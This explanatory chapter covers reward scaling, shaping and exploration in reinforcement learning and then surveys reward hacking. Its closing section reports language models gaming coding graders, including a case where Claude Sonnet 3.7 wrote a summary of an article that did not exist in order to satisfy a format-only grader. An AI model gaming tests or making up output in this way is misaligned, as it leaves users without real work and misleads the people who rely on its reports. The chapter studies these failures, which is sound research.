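DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and outperformed specialised methods across them. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Its success depended on much more than rescaling rewards, since it also had a new model of the environment and a larger network.

Sullivan and colleagues tried to separate these causes by adding DreamerV3's techniques to PPO, a widely used algorithm that does not learn a model of its environment. With clipped rewards, the techniques made little difference on the 57 Atari games. Without clipping, they recovered most of the performance that clipping gives, but PPO still did slightly worse than it did with clipping alone.

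Symlog accounted for most of the benefit, even though the table shows that it badly undervalues gambles. This error does less damage in PPO than in Q-learning, where the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO's actor learns its policy directly, and the critic's estimates are mainly used to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The list of possible returns, which fixes the undervaluing, generally made PPO worse.

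On 35 control tasks whose returns already lay between 0 and 1,000, the techniques did not improve performance, and some made it worse. They are useful when the size of the rewards is unknown, but a designer who already knows it may do better without them.

### Dividing by the spread of marks in language models

GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, also rescales its rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the answer's advantage.

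Subtracting the average is safe here because each answer is a complete episode with one mark, so adding a constant to all marks changes nothing. Multiplying all marks by a positive constant also has no effect, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor.

If a fraction p of the answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). A correct answer then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). The table shows these advantages for groups of eight.

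| Correct answers | Correct: average subtracted | Standard deviation | Correct: advantage | Wrong: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

In a group of eight answers, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, while each correct answer gets 1 when four are correct. Subtracting the average makes the lone answer's advantage 1.75 times as large (0.875 against 0.5), and dividing by the standard deviation multiplies that ratio by about 1.5. The effect is stronger in larger groups. With one correct answer in 64, the division gives the question four times the weight of one that the model answers correctly half the time.

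In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues argue that this division biases training towards questions that are very hard or very easy for the model, where the marks vary least. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the average but doesn't divide.

The bias can lower accuracy. Without the division, training pushes up the sum of the success rates p across all questions. With the division and large groups, it pushes up the sum of 2 × arcsin(√p), which rises most steeply near 0 and near 1. Suppose a change to the model raises its success rate on one question from 1% to 5% and lowers it on another from 50% to 45%. The average success rate falls by half a percentage point, but the arcsine sum gains 0.25 on the first question and loses only 0.10 on the second, so training favours the change.

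This weighting need not be a fault. A developer may want a model to make progress on hard problems even if average accuracy falls somewhat, and a rare correct answer to a hard question can teach the model to do something it could not do before. The weighting is harder to defend for easy questions, where it magnifies the effect of an occasional mistake. The weights also come from a formula, whereas a developer who wanted to favour hard questions could choose them directly.

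The division causes a separate problem when marks are fine-grained. Suppose a grader gives seven answers 0.70 and the eighth 0.71. The eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer, although the difference may be noise in the grader. DreamerV3 guards against this by never dividing by less than 1, but standard GRPO has no such limit.

Liu and colleagues also removed GRPO's division by the length of each answer. This division spreads an answer's advantage over its words, so a 1,000-word wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty per word that a 100-word wrong answer gets. This encourages the model to make its wrong answers longer. With Dr. GRPO, the model kept its accuracy while using fewer words. One would expect removing the division by length to shorten answers, so this result is weaker evidence about the division by the standard deviation.

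A compromise is to subtract each group's average but divide by the standard deviation across a batch of questions. All questions in the batch then share one divisor, which keeps the learning steps at a steady size without giving extra weight to the hardest and easiest questions. This works only if marks mean the same thing throughout the batch. If one grader marks out of 1 and another out of 100, the second grader's questions will dominate training, much as high-scoring games would if an agent learned several games at once from raw points.

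## Adding rewards when points are rare

Rescaling cannot help an agent that never receives a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from a key on the far side of the opening room. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb another ladder. The player loses a life after a bad fall or after touching the skull. Early DQN agents, which explored only by taking random actions, scored about zero.

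Suppose a task needs an unbroken chain of correct decisions, and half of the available actions are correct at each decision. The table shows how often random play would complete the chain in 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions.

| Decisions in the chain | Chance of completing it | Expected successes in 50 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,900 |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 2.4 |
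| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.0016 |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.000001 |

Adding ten decisions to the chain makes success by random actions about a thousand times rarer. Longer training hardly helps, because ten times as much play lets random actions complete a chain only three or four decisions longer.

Until its first success, the agent has nothing to learn from. Its estimates all stay at zero, as in the column of three squares, so it keeps acting at random. Designers can add rewards for progress or for reaching unfamiliar situations, or they can start the agent closer to the points.

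### Paying for progress

Adding rewards for intermediate progress is called reward shaping. An early attempt shows how it can go wrong. In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle by choosing how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Randløv (1998) reports in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that the agent learned to balance from only a punishment for falling. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. This punishment was easy to learn from because a beginner falls constantly.

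Riding to a particular place is much harder to achieve by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, combined the two tasks. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem that explains the problem, quotes their report that the agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point. On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then moves 40 metres away again. The agent was rewarded for the first half of the lap and was not punished for the second.

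The same thing happens in a corridor. Suppose an agent stands five steps from an exit worth 10 points, γ is 0.99, and the designer adds +1 for each step towards the exit. Walking straight out has a return of 14.5, with 9.6 from the exit and 4.9 from the added rewards. Stepping forward and back forever earns +1 on every other step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99²) = 50.3. The exit would have to be worth about 49 points for leaving to be the best policy.

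Subtracting 1 point for each step away would remove most of the gain. But discounting makes the later penalty count for slightly less than the earlier reward, so a small distortion remains.

### A shaping reward that cannot change the best policy

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that removes the distortion exactly. In 1999 they proved that a designer can add the following reward to every step without changing which policies are best:

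F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ (phi) is any function that assigns a number to each situation. Φ is called the potential, by analogy with height in physics. A walker who goes uphill and comes back down ends at the starting height.

To prove it, add up the discounted shaping rewards over three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

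The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. Over T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends and Φ stays within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. If the task ends, the designer sets Φ to zero at the end, so the first term is also zero.

The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does, so shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

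In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps left to the exit, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the exit. A step forward from the start earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and stepping back to the start earns −0.95. The table lists the return from each source.

| Behaviour | Exit | +1 per step towards the exit | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight out | 9.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.3 | 5 |
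| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With the potential-based reward, all three behaviours gain exactly 5, so their totals differ only in what they earn at the exit. A single round trip still earns a little, 1.04 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.10. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that loops may earn positive shaping rewards like this one. These rewards don't favour looping, because an agent that never loops collects the same shaping total in other ways.

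Designers can easily forget to set Φ to zero at the end of an episode. Suppose a designer working on Montezuma's Revenge sets Φ to 0 at the entrance and 10 beside the key, and episodes end when the agent loses a life. If the agent dies beside the key after 50 steps and Φ stays at 10, it keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 10, or about 6 points, that it would not get by dying at the entrance. This gives it an incentive to die beside the key. If Φ is zero after death, the last step gives a shaping reward of −10, which cancels the gain.

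Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other reward that depends only on a single step is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Other shaping rewards can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer needs to know something about the task to be sure.

### StarCraft agents and regenerating shields

Games often include things that restore themselves, and agents can collect a shaping reward from them repeatedly. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in StarCraft II in which a separate agent controls each soldier on one side. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's hit points or shields, but the shields of one race, the Protoss, regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, describes what happened in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts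 of surprising AI behaviour. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of finishing off the Protoss units.

Suppose an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 hit points, and each point of damage earns a reward of 1. An agent that kills the enemy at once earns 150. An agent that strips the shield ten times, letting it recover each time, and then kills the enemy earns 650.

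A potential-based reward would have removed this gain. If Φ is the negative of the enemy's total remaining hit points and shields, damage raises Φ and gives the agents a reward, while shield recovery lowers Φ and takes the same amount away, apart from discounting. The original reward included damage but not recovery, much as the bicycle reward included only progress toward the goal.

Dharna and colleagues write that after the designers fixed the shield problem, the agents found a fault in the simulator. The agents left the area where the learning program controlled them, so StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought competently. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning until they watched them play. The designers then changed the boundary so that the computer player could not step in. But Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, says this behaviour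 appeared in the first experiments, which had no reward shaping, so it may not have followed the shield repair. If he is right, the shaping reward did not cause it. Even a plain reward for winning would have favoured letting a better player fight.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A safe potential may still be useless. For example, if Φ is the same everywhere, the theorem holds but the agent learns almost nothing from it. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each situation under the best policy. With that potential, the best action in every situation has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent would hardly need to look ahead. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, but a rough estimate can still help. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid in which each move succeeded 80% of the time.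 The potential was minus the number of moves left, estimated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora (2003) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives only the ordinary reward but starts with its action values set to Φ. The potential is therefore a first guess at the values, which experience then corrects. Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence does not generally carry over to neural networks.

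The first guess can mislead an agent for a long time. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the exit, γ is 0.99, and the agent is 150 steps away. A step towards the exit earns 2.49, but a step away also earns 0.51. If the agent tries the step away first, that action looks better than the ones it hasn't tried, whose estimates are still zero. It will eventually learn better, since the theorem guarantees that leaving is still the best policy, but the shaping reward has slowed it down. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the whole potential measurably improved learning with neural networks, although in theory the constant does not change the best policy.

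Perhaps for such reasons, many engineers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler shaping rewards that can change the best policy. Studies that found faster learning with potential-based rewards were mostly limited to grids and other small problems.

The theorem also applies only to the reward the designer wrote, which may not capture what the designer wanted. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a cleaning robot in a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt. A sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty, and the robot's reward was the change in that count. Osei added a potential based on the distance to the nearest dirt, or to the bin when the robot was carrying some. The trained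 robot covered two patches with rugs and delivered nothing to the bin. Covering dirt earned the same sensor-based reward as removing it, and shaping did not change that, as the theorem guarantees.

### Rewards for novelty

Shaping requires the designer to know what progress looks like. In an unfamiliar maze, the designer may know only that the agent should explore more. Many researchers therefore add a bonus for reaching situations the agent has rarely or never encountered.

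The simplest version counts visits. If N is the number of times the agent has been in a situation, a common bonus is β/√N, where β sets its size. With β at 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Because the bonus for a situation shrinks with each visit, the agent keeps moving towards situations it has visited less often.

Counting how often an agent has seen each exact screen is nearly useless in Atari games. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an agent sees only a tiny fraction of so many possible situations, so most counts are still zero at the end of training. A screen with the player one pixel further right counts as new and earns the full bonus, even though nothing important has changed.

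One solution is to estimate how often the agent has seen something similar. Suppose a statistical model gives the current screen a probability ρ, and a slightly higher probability ρ′ after learning from that screen once more. If the model were simply counting, with N sightings among n screens, these would be ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

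For example, if ρ is 0.02 and ρ′ is 0.0297, N is about 2. The model generalizes across similar screens, so a screen can have a high estimated count even if the agent has never seen that exact screen. The 2016 agent that averaged 1,127 points in Montezuma's Revenge used a bonus of this kind. Sasikumar applied the model to features of the screen that the agent already used to estimate values, which reduced the computation needed.

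Random network distillation, or RND, uses two neural networks instead of counting. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of meaningless numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the same screen, training only on screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the size of the second network's error, which is small on screens it has trained on many times and usually large on screens unlike any in its training. If each visit cut the error by a tenth, it would fall to 35% of its original size after ten visits and to half a percent after fifty.

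*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports that RND averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge. A novelty bonus suits this game because new rooms contain the keys and treasures that earn points, and because dying usually sends the agent back to a place it already knows. In Pitfall!, another exploration game, RND scored −3. Rewards there are even sparser and many rooms look alike, so a new room may earn little bonus.

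### Endless novelty

A novelty bonus fails if something in the environment never becomes familiar. The standard example is a television showing random pictures. An agent that earns a bonus for surprise can watch it forever.

Suppose the bonus is the squared error in predicting the next screen, and a light is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability at each step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the bonus stays at 0.25 or more however much the agent learns. RND handles this light better because its second network predicts a fixed function of the current screen, and it soon learns the outputs for both screens. But a television that shows a new pattern every time keeps producing unfamiliar screens, and Mhammedi and Cohan say RND can keep assigning high novelty to random observations.

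Peter Whidden's agent for Pokémon Red ran into this problem because the game's rewards are far apart. A player may take tens of thousands of actions before winning the first badge. Dharna and colleagues include Whidden's account of the first reward he tried. The program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none matched closely, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

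The reward worked at first, and the agent left the room where the game begins and went outside. But then it stayed in one part of the first town. The animations of water, flowers and people walking around there kept combining into screens that the program counted as new, so the agent earned more by watching them than by walking to the next town.

Discounting makes such a trap stronger. If the flowers earn 0.1 per step indefinitely and γ is 0.99, staying has a return of 10. If the next town is 100 steps away over familiar ground and offers bonuses with a return of 20 on arrival, leaving has a return of only 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3.

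Whidden solved the problem by requiring a screen to differ more from the stored ones before it counted as new. The flowers no longer qualified, and the agent explored the rest of the map. This worked because the animations changed less of the screen than a new place did. In a game where small changes matter, such as a door opening in the distance, a high threshold could cause the agent to miss them. Dharna and colleagues add that rewarding novelty in a more abstract description of the screen might not solve the problem, since the agent could look for endless variety in that description instead.

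### Making novelty bonuses safe

Even without an endless source of novelty, a bonus can make the agent prefer exploring to scoring. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that such bonuses may lack the potential-based form and so may change which policy is best. One remedy is to shrink the bonuses to zero by the end of training, as the PIES algorithm does (Forbes and colleagues, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, 2025).

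Another remedy takes back all the bonuses before the episode ends. An agent that earns 3 for one new room and 2 for another later loses the equivalent of 5, so the bonuses cannot raise its total return. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent that learns to foresee the deduction has little reason to explore. Bahrpeyma reports that earlier corrections of this kind did no better on Montezuma's Revenge than having no bonus.

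Forbes and colleagues instead adjust the bonus only where it would change the agent's choice. Their method, ADOPS, estimates future points and future bonuses separately. Suppose the best action is worth 10 points with no bonus, and another is worth 8 points with a bonus of 5. The agent would choose the second action because its total is 13, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 2. When two actions are worth the same number of points, the bonus can still lead the agent to choose the more novel one.

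This explains why the method suits Montezuma's Revenge. Before the agent has found any points, it expects the same score from every action, so it can use novelty to choose between them. Once it knows where the points are, they take priority over novelty. On this game, ADOPS kept the benefit of the bonus, which the earlier corrections had lost. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and its adjustments depend on estimates that may be wrong while the agent is still learning.

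### Starting from a demonstration or a saved state

A long chain of decisions is much easier to learn in pieces. Suppose someone has recorded a successful run of 30 decisions, and at each decision half the available actions work. An agent that starts five decisions from the end and acts at random succeeds once in 32 tries on average. After it has learned those five, training can start it ten decisions from the end, where it needs only five new correct decisions to reach the part it has already learned. Over six stages, the agent needs about 190 tries to find the first success in each, compared with about a billion tries to find one from the beginning. Mhammedi and Cohan call methods of this kind backward learning.

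Because the agent trains on the real reward, it can improve on the recording. Researchers can also add demonstrations directly to the experience an agent learns from. Osei did this for the cleaning robot because it was unlikely to discover the long chain of actions needed to deliver dirt, whereas covering dirt takes only one action. Half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrated episodes, and Osei also added a penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it. The robot then delivered two of the four patches and covered none, though the experiment does not show how much of this was due to the demonstrations. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and the robot's performance fell back towards its old level.

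If nobody can demonstrate the task, an algorithm may find a successful run by saving promising situations and returning to them, as Go-Explore does. Mhammedi and Cohan built a method called GowU on the same principle. It runs many copies of a game at once, each taking mostly random actions for a short stretch. A copy that loses a life restarts from the position of the surviving copy with the most points. If several copies are tied, GowU uses RND's error to pick the one in the least familiar place. The search doesn't learn a policy for choosing actions, so there is no need to retrain the agent each time the bonus changes.

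Exploration failed without the novelty measure, because copies that have not scored are all tied. When the measure was included, the searches in Montezuma's Revenge found runs averaging 98,249 points. Mhammedi and Cohan then used these runs as demonstrations for backward learning, with only the game's own rewards. The table shows the average scores of the resulting policies. MEME is a successor to Agent57 that also uses novelty bonuses, and the version of Go-Explore in the table had no game-specific help.

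| Game | RND | MEME | Go-Explore | GowU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 9,429 | 43,791 | 196,312 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 7,821 | 6,945 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 2,583 | 2,281 | 6,436 |

Go-Explore and GowU could restore saved states during exploration and the other two could not, so the comparison suggests that getting back to a promising place was a large part of the difficulty. It does not show that novelty bonuses are useless. Learning a reliable policy from the discovered runs took far more frames than finding them.

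### Which method suits which task

A potential-based reward is a good first choice when a designer can measure progress with a number that falls whenever progress is undone. In an open field, that number can be based on the straight-line distance to the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance can lead the agent into a dead end, so the length of the actual route is a better basis if the designer knows it. A novelty bonus requires less knowledge, but it suits tasks in which unfamiliar places tend to lead to points and few things change at random. It is a poor choice for a robot that could break something while exploring.

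Demonstrations are most useful when a person can do the task but random play almost never succeeds. Returning to saved states requires a simulator, but no demonstrator or measure of progress. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that resetting a physical robot to an arbitrary earlier state is often impractical, although a policy trained in simulation does not need resets afterwards.

These methods also work together. For three tasks with a simulated robot hand, Mhammedi and Cohan gave each copy a single extra reward of +1 when the hand first touched the door handle, hammer or ball. If the hand lost contact, the search treated that copy as a failure, so it could not let go and touch the object again for a second reward. They then trained the final policies on task completion alone, and these succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials.

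The same problem arises when language models are trained on questions they almost never answer correctly. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, about 99% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one. All the marks in such a group are equal, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Returning to a promising state is unusually easy here, because the state is just the text written so far. Mhammedi and Cohan suggest using a measure of uncertainty to choose which partial answers to continue, but they have not tested this.

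## Recognising an agent that earns points without doing the task

Rising reward during training shows only that the agent is getting better at earning reward. The curve can look the same whether the agent has learned the intended task or found a loophole that earns high reward without doing it. Researchers call exploiting such a loophole reward hacking, and in games they have usually discovered it by watching the agent play.

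### Scores that miss the task

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. OpenAI tested learning algorithms on an internal set of racing games that included CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

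The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after being hit. It drove in a large circle, timed so that it hit all three just as they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, so anyone who saw only the scores would have thought it was an excellent racer.

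To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each target is worth 100 points and a boat hits 30 of them in a 90-second race, for a total of 3,000. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every 7.5 seconds, a boat that circles there for 90 seconds hits all three 12 times and earns 3,600. It can also keep scoring after the other boats have finished.

Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The mechanism is the same as with StarCraft's regenerating shields, since the agent gains points for hitting a target and loses none when the target reappears. But the points for targets came from the game's own scoring rule, which OpenAI used unchanged.

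In Road Runner, a bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote that chases it. If the bird dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1. A learning agent earns more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master, so agents often learn to die on purpose. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "Score Exploit".

A similar strategy emerged in Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy instead of reinforcement learning. In each round, their method made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played one game with each, and combined the 50 with the highest scores. Because it selected networks by score, it could favour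 the same loopholes even though it used no step-by-step rewards.

One of the resulting agents gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the cycle. This was possible because Chrabaszcz and colleagues had let training games continue after a lost life, so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives.

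NetHack, a dungeon game played with text symbols, has the same kind of gap between score and task. The aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escape with it. The running score gives 50 points for each new level reached, but killing a handful of weak monsters can earn as many. Deeper levels are also far more dangerous. Agents trained on this score can therefore do well by staying on the early levels and killing monsters there, without making progress towards the amulet.

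### Games that break their own rules

The games in the cases above worked as designed, but other agents have earned points from programming errors. Another of the Q*bert agents completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level. The cubes began to blink, and the score rose to almost a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game behaved this way.

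The trick was unreliable. The same network played 30 games that differed only in a short random delay at the start, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The average was 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. A few games scored near a million and many scored far less, with hardly any near the average.

In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan reported a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the player jumps left from the rope and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points, as if the player had used it. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can keep fetching it and earning points this way forever.

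The bug appeared during GowU's search, before Mhammedi and Cohan trained any policy on the results. Because the search favours the copy of the game with the most points, a copy that kept repeating the trick would always be ahead, and the search would never leave the level. They therefore added a check that runs whenever a copy scores points. It compares part of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room and looks for sudden movement near the rope. If it detects both the room and the movement, the search treats that copy as dead.

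The two kinds of case need different repairs. Fixing the bug in Q*bert would make its score meaningful again, but CoastRunners has no bug to fix, so the designer would have to change the reward. Sometimes telling them apart takes judgement. Some of Mhammedi and Cohan's best policies in Montezuma's Revenge walk back and forth between the first room and the next one, waiting for the key to reappear, because this can be quicker than fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan accept this as a feature of the game, since some levels require the first room's key more than once, but a designer who wanted an agent that explores might disagree.

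### What case reports cannot show

Collections of such stories provide little evidence of how often reward hacking happens. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved. In one, an agent sought out hallucinations inside a video game to fake success. The collection is valuable for its detail, but its editors chose the cases because they were surprising. Nobody counted the projects in which agents did what their designers wanted, so the 26 cases could have come from a hundred projects or a hundred thousand.

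The selection may also have the opposite effect. An agent whose cheating looks like good play is harder to notice than a burning boat going in circles, so it may never appear in a collection.

Case reports are also weak evidence about causes, because they seldom establish whether the agent did the best it could under a bad reward or got stuck before finding something better. To find out, researchers need experiments in which they know both the reward and the true task.

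### More capable agents can do worse

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt published such an experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood sugar control, along with the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward and trained agents on plausible proxies for it. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of actions and the accuracy of observations.

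More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones, even though the proxies looked reasonable. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The true aim is a short average journey time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic, but agents with larger networks learned to stop the car before it merged, because merging slows all the cars behind it.

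Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If it stops and stays there, the other nine drive at 24 and the average is (9 × 24 + 0)/10 = 21.6. Stopping therefore improves the proxy, average speed, even though the waiting driver never completes the journey.

In some settings, the agents' behaviour switched suddenly to a different kind as their networks grew, and the true reward fell sharply while the proxy reward kept rising. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt call these switches phase transitions. They make it risky to judge a reward by how weaker agents behave, since a small agent may do the task properly only because it has not found another way to earn points.

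The study shows that better learning cannot be relied on to fix a bad reward, and that it can turn a harmless flaw into a serious one. Goodhart's law and the theorem that nearly all proxies are hackable both give reason to expect this. But some of the proxies led to no reward hacking, and all the settings were simulations, so the study does not show that greater ability always makes matters worse.

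### The same behaviour for opposite reasons

When an agent does the wrong thing, either the learning or the reward may be at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a browser tool for teaching reinforcement learning, includes an example small enough to solve exactly. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and should reach the opposite corner, which is eight steps away and worth 10 points. It loses 0.1 points for each step before that. Two pits on the way end the episode, and the nearer one is four steps from the start. The discount factor is 0.95.

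Normally an agent loses 10 points for walking into a pit. Jueng changed this penalty to a reward of +5 in one experiment and +20 in another. In both, Q-learning produced an agent that walked into a pit in all ten training runs.

The returns show that the two results have different causes. The route to the goal has seven steps that cost 0.1 and an eighth that earns 10:

10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.98 − 0.60 = 6.38

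If a pit is worth P points, the route to it has a return of

P × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857P − 0.285

| Pit reward | Return from the goal | Return from a pit | Best policy | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Go to the goal | Go to a pit |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Go to a pit | Go to a pit |

The two routes are equally good when P is 7.77. When P is +5, the agent is making a mistake under the reward it was given. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, so the agent fell into a pit in every training episode before it could discover anything better. When P is +20, the agent has found the best policy, and the fault is in the reward.

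The remedies differ too. At +5, the designer could make the agent explore more or start some episodes near the goal. At +20, those changes would only give the agent more evidence that the pit earns the most reward, so the designer has to change the reward. The two cases are easy to confuse, and Jueng admits to first reading the +5 result as reward hacking.

The same comparison helps with the Atari cases. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also trained agents on Seaquest, the submarine game. Most dived to the bottom and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. No training run produced an average above 2,850 points, while the expert in DeepMind's 2013 study scored 28,010. Better play earns far more points, so those agents had learned badly. CoastRunners is closer to the +20 case, since circling scored higher than finishing the course normally could.

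Road Runner is harder to classify because the game's design lets an agent gain points by dying, but the agent keeps doing it because it has learned too little. Saunders and colleagues call dying on purpose a local optimum: small changes to the agent's behaviour lower the score, although a very different policy might do better. Suppose dying lets the agent replay part of Level 1 for 2,000 points, while a beginner earns 500 on Level 2 and a skilled player earns 5,000 there. An agent that has not yet learned Level 2 then scores more by dying, but doing so keeps it from getting the practice it needs to improve.

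### Programs that pass tests without solving the problem

Language models that write code can also score well without doing the task. The grader usually runs unit tests, which are short checks that a program gives the right output for particular inputs. If the tests check a sorting function on three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists will pass without being able to sort any other list. In 2025 Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned to exploit flaws of this general kind while training on coding tasks.

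Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how often trained models earn points without doing the task. In their coding tasks, one unit test expects a wrong answer. A model has three attempts, sees which tests failed after each one, and may decline to submit any code. Because no correct program can pass the faulty test, a model that passes every test has submitted code that satisfies the tests instead of correctly solving the problem.

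They also built tasks with no coding problem. In one, the model has to complete a set of short tasks stored in separate files, but one file is empty. The grader checks only that the answer is in the right format, and the model has this information. After reading the grading program, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Other models in the study did similar things. All the leading models they tested exploited the grading at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did it most, and the two Claude models did it least.

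Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models to find out whether reinforcement learning contributes to exploiting the grading. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first that developers had trained further, partly with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited the grading more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. An increase of 170% would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the training, since much of it used coding and maths problems.

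This is stronger evidence than a list of incidents, because each comparison starts from the same model. But the study acknowledges that the models without the extra training sometimes could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's results suggest that the two are hard to separate.

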